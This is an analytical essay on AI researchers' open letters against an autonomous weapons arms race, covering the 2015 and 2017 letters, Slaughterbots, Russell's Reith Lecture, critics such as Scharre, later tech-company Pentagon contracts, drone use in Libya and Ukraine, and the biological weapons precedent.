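# AI researchers' open letters against an autonomous weapons arms race

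## What the two letters, the film and the lecture said

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose member states decide by consensus. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban, and in August 2017 the founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the CCW's member states. A short film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), and a BBC Reith Lecture (2021) warned the general public about such weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed both letters, initiated the film and gave the lecture.

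The researchers used examples to explain what they meant by autonomous weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, describes armed quadcopters that can "search for and eliminate people meeting certain pre-defined criteria". It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all their targeting decisions. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. The programmer writes the program but does not choose its moves, and within a few turns the game reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, the weapon chooses its target based on what its camera picks up after launch, which the operator cannot know when sending it off. States still dispute exactly which weapons count as autonomous.

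### The 2015 letter

Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, announced the four-paragraph letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The signatories thought that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and that the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They wrote that a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with developing such weapons.

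The signatories then compared the weapons to the Kalashnikov rifle, and most of their argument rests on that comparison. They argued that armed quadcopters, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly material that is hard to obtain, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and sooner or later the black market would carry them to terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They said such weapons would be ideal for tasks including assassination and the selective killing of an ethnic group. The letter offers no evidence that the weapons would spread from one power's programme to many arsenals, or from those arsenals to the black market, and it gives no dates beyond "a matter of time". It also mentions that robots spare their owner's soldiers but make it easier to go to war, a familiar trade-off that it doesn't try to settle.

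The signatories also said that most researchers in their field did not want to build such weapons and objected to anyone else giving AI a bad name by building them, since a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. They pointed to chemists and biologists, who had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and to physicists, who had supported the bans on space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

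The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". "Offensive" appears to leave room for defences such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much a person must know and decide before a weapon attacks. The signatories defined neither term, which probably made the letter easier to sign but left diplomats the difficult work of defining them.

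The list of signatories stayed open, so the count depends on the date. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported over 1,000 researchers on the day of the announcement. A day later, Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) gave more than 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others. Two undated copies of the letter give later counts, with 2,274 researchers and 12,904 others in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* and 2,981 and 17,190 in Stop Killer Robots (2015). By 2022 Russell was counting 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and in May 2026 the counter on the letter's page stood at 34,378. Early signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

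### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh released the second letter two years later at the same conference, held that year in Melbourne. In December 2016 the CCW's member states had agreed to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts. The group's first meeting was due to open on 21 August 2017, but the UN cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders regretted the cancellation, offered their engineers' technical advice and urged governments to double their efforts at the meeting, now planned for November.

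*Killer robots* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's press release, counts 116 founders from 26 countries, but the counter on the letter's page shows 110 signatures. Musk signed again, as did Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, signed as company founders. Founders from China and Russia also signed, including those of the robot makers UBTECH and Promobot.

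The founders left out the Kalashnikov comparison and the point about raw materials. They warned instead of war on a greater scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", of weapons that despots and terrorists would use against innocent populations, and of weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways". Hacking endangers a weapon's owner as well as its target, so even a well-defended military has some reason for caution.

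Their request was also milder than the headlines suggested. The founders asked states to find means to "prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from misuse and to avoid destabilising effects. The word "ban" does not appear in the letter, but the press release says the founders urged the UN to ban the weapons' use, and it quotes Walsh and Russell each calling for a ban in their own names. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) notes the difference and calls the letter "more circumspect", despite the article's own headline. A founder who wanted only a voluntary code could have signed the letter in good conscience, so it does not by itself show that 116 founders favoured a ban.

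### *Slaughterbots*

By 2017 Russell had concluded that officials and journalists were picturing the wrong danger. He told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a very senior US defence official had consulted his experts and reported no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried about scale. Once a machine can decide to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want". Weapons are scalable if an attack can use more of them without needing proportionately more people to operate them. Russell compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer.

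Russell wrote a one-page treatment for a film. The production company Space Digital turned it into a script that, by his account, kept little of the treatment, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the production. The film lasts under eight minutes. The chief executive of a fictional arms manufacturer, StratoEnergetics, walks on stage and shows an audience a tiny quadcopter with face recognition, evasive manoeuvres and a small explosive charge. It performs some tricks and then blasts open a mannequin's skull. Untraceable attacks follow on the US Congress and on university students in several countries. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that they can still prevent this future.

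The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Every drone in it is computer-generated, even the one in the executive's hand, yet Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues took the sales pitch for a real one. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since he believed such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell guessed, in the interview with Crowder, that a wartime crash programme would take less than two years. He thought it would need good engineering but no research breakthrough, partly because such a weapon would be useful even if it worked only half the time. His argument concerned only whether the drone could be built. The defence analyst Paul Scharre soon challenged the film on whether states would mass-produce it and whether defences would stop it.

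### The Reith Lecture and Scott's criticism

Russell was the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series by a prominent thinker, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs. He gave four lectures in four British cities. The second, "The Future Role of AI in Warfare", took place in Manchester on 3 November 2021, and BBC Radio 4 broadcast it on 8 December.

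Keith Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* (2022) describes Russell's BBC lecture as in effect a talk on why lethal autonomous weapons are bad, with swarms of small killing drones as the main threat. Russell also told the audience that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had already been used in Libya. Scott, who teaches at De Montfort University and writes on cyber warfare, found the talk interesting and well expressed, but objected that the BBC presented Russell as the expert on the whole question when he had campaigned for years on one side of it. By Scott's timing, Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 73.72% of the programme. The ten people who asked questions or commented had about seven minutes between them, and the three with defence posts had less than five.

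The timings prove little, since a lecturer is supposed to do most of the talking, and Scott concedes that the programme was "a 'lecture', not a 'debate'". His complaint about the title is stronger, because listeners who expected to hear about the role of AI in warfare heard about only one use of it, which Scott thinks is not the most likely one. Most soldiers have non-combat jobs, and he expects AI to matter sooner in maintenance, resupply and medical aid. By the figures he cites, combat troops made up 11% of the US Army in 2005, during the Iraq war. He also faults Russell for ignoring software that sifts battlefield data and sets out options for a human commander.

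On policy, though, Russell and Scott disagree less than Scott's criticism suggests. Russell opens his 2022 essay by saying that he does not want to ban all military AI, and he thinks that some of it, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could do good. He has no general objection to defence research. His proposal would not cover remotely piloted drones, or antimissile systems, which are autonomous but aim at missiles rather than people. In 2017 he had already told Crowder that he was not trying to stop the use of AI for logistical planning or intelligence analysis. Scott's charge of neglect is therefore a fair criticism of the broadcast but largely irrelevant as an objection to the ban.

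Scott's other objection does bear on the ban. He calls it "arguably naïve" to stop research on autonomous weapons, because adversaries "will surely not be as punctilious" and because a country that does no such research cannot learn how to defeat them. He is less consistent about how near the danger is. He accepts the report from Libya and calls terrorist use a real threat, but also suggests that the threat may not exist yet. Russell answers the point about adversaries by arguing that even the strongest states lose if these weapons become cheap and common. This claim about national interest does not depend on anything in the broadcast.

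### What the signatories and their companies did next

The 2015 letter's claim about the profession is easier to check than its forecasts, and for some years events supported it. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. In July of that year the Future of Life Institute (2018) published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Musk signed it. The pledge went further than the letters, which asked governments to act but did not commit their signatories to anything.

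In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to pursue AI applications in weapons or in surveillance that violates international norms, the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the new principles, cites a "global competition" for leadership in AI and a need for democracies to win it. Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said he still thought the world should not have lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them". The new principles cover military AI of every kind, much of which the 2015 letter had accepted, so adopting them did not in itself break with the letter. But Hassabis explained Google's policy by what rivals were doing, which is how the signatories had expected an arms race to work.

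Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder reported that the later phases include target acquisition and eventually engagement. The drones might not count as autonomous weapons if a person names every target aloud, but the entry is still hard to reconcile with a pledge not to support the development of such weapons. Google also entered, and its proposal was among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

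The feud in that headline was over how the US military may use commercial AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons was that AI is not yet reliable enough for them. Better technology would remove that objection but not the one in the letters, because the researchers of 2015 were worried about autonomous weapons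 that did work.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the other companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms, agreeing to "any lawful purpose" or similar wording. Google's contract has a clause stating that its AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the clause does not bind the Pentagon. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about a thousand. Unlike in 2018, management did not give way. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after spending two months trying to prevent the agreement, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

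None of this refutes the claim that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons. The protests are weak evidence for it, because people who sign letters select themselves and are a poor sample of a profession. The comparison with chemists has held up less well. Anyone who wants a nerve agent needs chemists willing to make one, so chemists can obstruct the work by refusing. A general-purpose model can be put to military use without that willingness, because its developers improve it for other reasons and the customer decides later what to do with it. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone, and was more worried about the precedent that the contracts set for later systems. The founders recognised the general problem in 2017, when they described their own technologies as ones that "may be repurposed"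 for autonomous weapons.

A supplier's refusal still has some effect. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites media reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems months after the blacklisting, even as it relied more on OpenAI's models.

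## Would an arms race put these weapons in terrorists' hands?

The 2015 letter's forecast about terrorists and warlords rests on three premises, to which Russell added a fourth:

1. If one major power develops autonomous weapons, others follow.
2. The weapons need no scarce material, so they become cheap.
3. Cheap weapons leak to the black market.
4. No weapon needs its own operator, so a few people can launch very many.

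The letter does not include the claim about operators, although Russell had made it to diplomats in Geneva earlier that year. Without it, the other three premises imply only that one more type of small arm would reach a black market that already has plenty. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons comes from their scalability rather than any superiority in combat.

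### Rivals, prices and leaks

Rivals do seem to follow one another. By 2022 Russell counted more than a dozen countries working on advanced autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on such weapons, expects competition to push people out of at least some decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. But Scharre also thinks that armies are slow to adopt new ways of fighting, and he expects large-scale machine warfare to be several decades away.

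In Ukraine the pressure to make weapons autonomous has come largely from jamming. A radio-controlled drone is of little use once the enemy cuts its link to the pilot, so better jamming gives an army a reason to let its drones finish attacks alone. Choussat (2026) compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. An army facing jamming wants autonomy whether or not its enemy has autonomous weapons. The signatories were roughly right that armies would push ahead, but a rival's promise not to build such weapons would reduce the pressure less than they assumed.

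Russell's argument is about small antipersonnel drones, not every weapon an arms race might produce. He told Breaking Defense that he was "not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks", because a new American tank costs around $9 million and there are cheaper ways to flatten a city. Small drones need no equivalent of enriched uranium, whose supply governments can guard, so it is plausible that a single drone would be cheap.

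The claim that an arms race would put these weapons in terrorists' hands is less plausible for a swarm. A reader commenting on Choussat's essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, put the price of a drone at $500, at which a million would cost $500 million. The same reader objected that anyone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately has cheaper means. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) describes highly autonomous, ready-made military systems as spreading quickly to anyone with enough money, including non-state actors, but adds that affordability arguably limits the risk. Mass production might bring the price of very small drones far below $500, though that is still a forecast.

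The comparison with the Kalashnikov suggests that thieves and corrupt officials would take autonomous weapons out of arsenals. By 2022, Russell was more worried that armed groups could convert civilian drones. *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022) argued that once someone had adapted the software for killing, there would be "no practical way to prevent the spread of this code". Russell therefore wanted governments to control the drones themselves, with checks on customers, limits on where a drone can fly and switches that disable it. This makes the spread of autonomous weapons look more likely than it did in the letter, but it also weakens the link to an arms race, because a group that converts a civilian drone may not need a major power to have built the weapon first.

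Some governments also help armed groups on purpose. Russell cites a report that Iran's Quds Force trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use. Dictators, whom the letter also mentions, can buy or make weapons. Scharre pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020) that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check on a dictator.

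### A million drones in a shipping container

Russell concedes that autonomy adds little to a small attack. He told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who would be more effective for now. Only someone who wanted to use tens of thousands would need to make them autonomous. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, explained why people can control only a limited number in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). A security guard can watch some 50 video feeds of empty corridors, but nobody can follow nearly as many drones through a battle in which people are moving and hiding.

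To illustrate scalability, Russell describes a "speculative scenario" in which a million small drones fit in a standard shipping container. They would barely fit in a 40-foot container, which holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone. Russell describes drones "only a few centimetres in diameter" and smaller than a tin of shoe polish. A drone measuring 6 by 6 by 1.8 centimetres would take up 65 cubic centimetres, so a million would fit if they had no packaging or launch equipment. A 20-foot container, which is also a standard size, would provide only half the space per drone.

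Nobody was selling such a drone when Russell made the estimate. In the same 2022 essay on non-state actors, he wrote that a fully autonomous quadcopter still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and power supply. If each one were 15 centimetres high, a 40-foot container would hold fewer than 1,800. Fitting a million into a container depends on special-purpose chips, which Russell expected to shrink the drones.

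The calculation also covers only storage. An attacker would still have to unload and launch the drones, and very small aircraft cannot carry much power for a long flight. Reliability would be less of a problem if the drones failed independently of one another, since 50,000 would be left even if 95% of a million failed. But bad weather or a software fault could stop most of them at once, and Kallenborn warns that in a swarm whose members share information, one drone's mistake could spread to 10,000 others. Defences could also stop many drones together.

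Manufacturing may be a greater obstacle than any of these. Russell told Breaking Defense that the barrier was mass-producing the weapons, not building a working prototype. A terrorist group would therefore need its own very large factory or a supplier that had one.

### Scharre's four doubts

Scharre doubted that governments would become that supplier. On 22 December 2017 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his critique of *Slaughterbots*, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, in which he called the film effective propaganda and a poor argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. His objection, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, was to four assumptions:

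- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell replied point by point, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Scharre (2018) thanked them on 2 February in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* and wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technologically feasible. He thought they disagreed largely about politics and how human institutions react to a new technology.

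Russell argues that a treaty can decide whether these weapons are mass-produced. He told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet nobody mass-produces the weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market. He later told Breaking Defense that without a similar ban, swarms from legal factories could become as easy to obtain as assault rifles. This comparison is a reason to think a ban might work, but not evidence that governments would want such drones. Three years after the film, a critic writing in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* saw nobody publicly developing them and concluded that they were probably "not so easy or useful". In 2026 Choussat's essay still described the "looming arrival" of miniature autonomous weapons, so Scharre's doubt has held up fairly well so far.

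Scharre and Russell's dispute about defences was partly about what needs defending. Scharre wrote that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam or net small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" would defeat the ones in the film. Chicken wire can protect a building but does little for people in the street. Russell told Crowder he knew of no countermeasure that worked against a large swarm. He mentioned a naval laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and pointed out that defensive swarms would have to be stationed almost everywhere that someone might attack. Scharre made a better argument to Breaking Defense, that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. The US military has been investing, but it has remained worried about drones. General Erik Kurilla, then head of US Central Command, told senators that attack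 drones were among the top threats and swarms an even "bigger concern", according to The Cipher Brief's *Former top NATO commander warns of drone swarm threat*.

Scharre and Russell disagreed less about whether these weapons would leak to terrorists than the tone of their exchange suggests. Scharre believed that governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but he thought the means of turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon were "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell also sees no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers. They still disagree only about large numbers, which a terrorist group would probably need a state's production line to obtain.

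In his rejoinder, Scharre partly conceded the point about terrorists' ability to coordinate. Within the previous few weeks, attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually drones that cooperate as a swarm. He still thought non-state actors were unlikely to carry out attacks large enough to count as mass destruction. With autonomous drones, a group would not need to find and coordinate thousands of pilots, but it would still have to pay for thousands of drones and hide them.

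### Can the weapons be both hard to develop and cheap?

In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) accept two of the letter's claims individually: that a major power's programme would probably start an arms race, and that autonomous weapons could possibly become as common as Kalashnikovs. But they find the two claims "jointly implausible". If only major powers can develop the weapons, they argue, development must be very expensive, and poor countries and armed groups will not soon be able to afford them. Their example is nuclear weapons, which started an arms race but which only a few states have acquired.

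The nuclear example is a poor match. Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because fissile material is so hard to obtain, and the letter identifies this as the difference between nuclear and autonomous weapons. The letter also says that a major power could set off the race, not that only major powers could develop autonomous weapons.

Copying a weapon also costs less than inventing it. A skilled team may need years to write a working targeting program, but copying it costs almost nothing. Ganascia and colleagues allow that military powers might pioneer weapons that others could then replicate more easily. But every drone in a swarm still needs its own motors, battery and explosive, so the hardware becomes cheap only if somebody mass-produces it.

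Ganascia and colleagues then point out that civilian industry now leads the military in information technology. This weakens their own objection, since makers of phones and hobby drones have already paid for much of the development. But it is a bigger problem for the signatories, because if the parts and most of the software come from the civilian market, a terrorist group can get them even if a ban on military development prevents an arms race. Russell has to answer that military production supplies large numbers of finished, working weapons, which the civilian market does not. So the case for preventing an arms race is strongest for very large attacks and weak for small ones.

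Ganascia and his two colleagues also doubted that autonomous weapons were only years away. They asked how a machine could tell a child soldier from a child playing at war if people cannot do so from the same photographs. This is a serious problem for an army that wants to obey the law, but much less of one for a terrorist. The three critics acknowledged that those who fight dirty wars may not care about precision.

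### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Russell's main example of an autonomous weapon that has already spread is the Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that he mentioned in his Reith Lecture. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how forces affiliated with the Government of National Accord, the UN-backed government in Tripoli, defeated Khalifa Haftar's troops in western Libya in 2020. According to the experts, uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The experts said the autonomous systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

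The panel had not said that an autonomous robot had killed anyone, though headlines soon announced the first such killing. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, noted in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone without human supervision. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew by themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive said that an operator presses the button and can call off the attack, according to EurAsian Times. Yet Russell points out that the company had advertised an "autonomous hit" capability and face recognition. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy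 when selling it and to play it down after the UN report.

Some of the press coverage made the evidence harder to judge. Aviation Week reported that the claim rested on a single confidential source, but the panel's footnote citing that source belongs to a sentence about electronic jamming. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge that took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces in general, whereas the experts were describing losses among those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. The same article quotes two specialists who read the report differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to find targets, while Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that "we don't necessarily know". An outside observer could hardly tell, because Kallenborn says a Kargu-2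 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

The case is also weak evidence for a black market. The panel recorded that Turkey transferred Kargus to forces on the side of the UN-backed government, although Russell wrote in 2022 that "non-state actors" had received them. The transfer broke an arms embargo, but it was a state arming its ally. A less famous entry in the panel's list fits the letter's prediction better. The panel recorded that the same forces received a Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, and named no state as responsible. The Harpy does choose its own targets, but because it hunts for radars, it is of little use to a terrorist who wants to attack a crowd.

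### Ukraine and the armed groups

Most of the drones that have spread since the letters were published are remotely piloted. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) counted at least 90 countries with drones, including 16 with armed ones, and noted that Islamic State and other non-state groups also had access to them. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* found that non-state actors had so far used swarms only "sparingly".

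Ukraine has since become the main testing ground for autonomy. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had carried out small autonomous attacks. Nobody had independently verified the claim when CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) reported it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there were tens of thousands of drones at the front, most of them remotely controlled and hardly any working together.

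*Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes how Ukraine attacked Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. Ukraine's security service said that when drones lost contact with their pilots, AI took over the flight and detonated them at their targets. Ukrainian units also use small swarms that coordinate their own movements under a single pilot. An officer said that a person sets the target and the drones do the rest.

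Neither the swarms nor the drones of June 2025 are autonomous weapons if a person has chosen the particular target, no matter how much of the flying the software does. They do weaken the link between the number of drones and the number of pilots, as the premise about operators requires. The attack on the bombers also supports part of Russell's case, because a small number of cheap drones destroyed at least 13 aircraft, worth $7 billion by Ukraine's estimate. But it took a state's security service to organise the attack, which used 117 drones, not a million.

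Expertise is spreading as well as equipment, and states are again responsible for much of this. In 2026 Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Struck Russian Tanker Off Libya Using New Libyan Bases, Officials Claim* relayed a French report that more than 200 Ukrainian officers and specialists were in western Libya under a deal that included training in drone warfare. The Libyan case shows how easily such skills could spread further, but neither this report nor the evidence from Ukraine shows a terrorist group using autonomous weapons. Even Choussat, who thinks few barriers remain to using drones for mass destruction, was still writing in July 2026 about what such weapons could do for terrorists in the future.

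## Does restraint serve powerful states?

A government that accepts the warning about terrorists may still think autonomous weapons would make it safer. When Russell addressed the CCW's member states in Geneva in 2015, he therefore appealed to national self-interest. He doubted that arguments from morality and honour would sway governments that distrust one another's morality and honour.

A strong state owes its lead to aircraft, ships and nuclear weapons that most of its enemies cannot afford, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would narrow that lead. If the strong state develops such a weapon first, it pays for the difficult research and leaves its enemies a model to copy. Tegmark likewise said, in an interview quoted in Al-Sibai's *MIT Professor Warns That Cartels Could Use “Slaughterbots” to Evade Justice*, that legalising these weapons is "clearly not in the national security interest"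 of the major military powers.

### The biological weapons precedent

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh support the argument with the history of biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 and visited Fort Detrick, where the army developed biological weapons. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls an officer telling him that the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because the United States should want strategic weapons to stay "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

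In 1966 Meselson and John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, organised a letter warning President Lyndon Johnson that chemical and biological weapons could become far cheaper than nuclear ones and put mass destruction within reach of more countries. More than 5,000 scientists signed it, including 17 Nobel laureates, according to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*, which describes its delivery to the White House in February 1967. In Kramer's *Scientists Consider, And Act On, Dangers of Biological Warfare* (1966), an article in *The Harvard Crimson*, Meselson argued that nobody could build a nuclear weapon in a workshop, but that biological weapons would be cheap once the pioneering stage was over, and then "an insane man could wipe out New York City". The AI researchers drew a similar contrast in 2015 between nuclear weapons and armed quadcopters.

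This letter is less closely connected to President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons than Russell's account suggests. The scientists asked Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam, to review American policy and to promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, but they did not ask him to give up the biological arsenal. Nixon did so in November 1969, almost three years after the letter reached the White House. By then, Meselson was writing papers for his friend Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser.

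The self-interest argument reached Nixon's staff. In another interview, for PBS's *plague war*, Meselson says one of the main arguments in the papers submitted to Nixon was that the United States was developing weapons that many other states, and even non-state groups, could use to destroy it. "Why pioneer it for other people?" he asks. But he never met Nixon and says he does not know the president's motives. A few months later Nixon also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Kissinger told Meselson that all that had mattered to Nixon in that decision was a passage about the president's own authority and credibility.

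The United States gave up biological weapons that worked. Meselson says large tests in the Pacific in 1968 were successful, and he calls it a myth that officials thought the weapons ineffective. But the country had little use for them, because it could already destroy an enemy with nuclear weapons. The comparison with autonomous weapons is weakest here. Armies want autonomous weapons for ordinary fighting, for example to keep drones useful when the enemy jams their radio links, and nuclear weapons don't meet that need.

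### Did Soviet cheating harm the states that complied?

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of which were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The British had proposed on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it from the draft. The programme stayed secret until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989.

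The states that complied never suffered a Soviet biological attack, but might have in a major war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, discusses how the General Staff might have used the weapons. He draws on former weapons scientists who lacked the clearance to know the actual plans. The possible targets included survivors of a nuclear war, military bases in Europe and the population of China. He judges that all NATO countries would have been poorly prepared. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Soviet cheating put America's allies at greater risk than America.

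An American biological arsenal would have done little to protect U.S. allies. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed defensive research. The complying states could not prepare for the threat because they did not know about it. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons looks sound even though the Soviet Union cheated, largely because those weapons added so little to what the United States already had.

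The Soviet biological weapons programme also supports the claim that states which pioneer a weapon teach their enemies how to make it, although the enemy in this case was a superpower and not a poor state or a terrorist group. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviets had apparently copied technical details of munitions from reports that the Pentagon carelessly published. The Soviet programme itself apparently led to almost no proliferation. Secrecy probably helped to limit its spread, and Meselson says nobody has ever developed a biological weapon without massive effort. Armies that use drones in battle every day cannot keep them nearly so secret, because the enemy can collect the wreckage.

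Restraint also failed to reassure Moscow. Soviet scientists who wanted money for genetic engineering told the leadership that the Americans were doing similar work, which Zilinskas counts among the reasons for the decision. American agencies had fed the Soviets false messages about a continuing secret programme, though Leitenberg concludes that these did not affect the outcome. Meselson mentions another theory, that Moscow took Nixon's renunciation for a trick to freeze the Soviet Union in an inferior position, but he does not know whether it is true.

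### Wallace's objection and a worked example

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the AI researchers' proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous", according to Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*. Wallace argued that bans fail because other countries cheat, that a treaty would weaken the United States, and that game theory gives reasons to reject one. In a joint reply, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh pointed to biological weapons as a case in which a ban had served American interests, and argued that a treaty changes the incentives if states can verify that others are keeping it. Wallace's first two arguments would count against almost any arms treaty, including some that have worked tolerably well, so most of the dispute depends on his argument from game theory.

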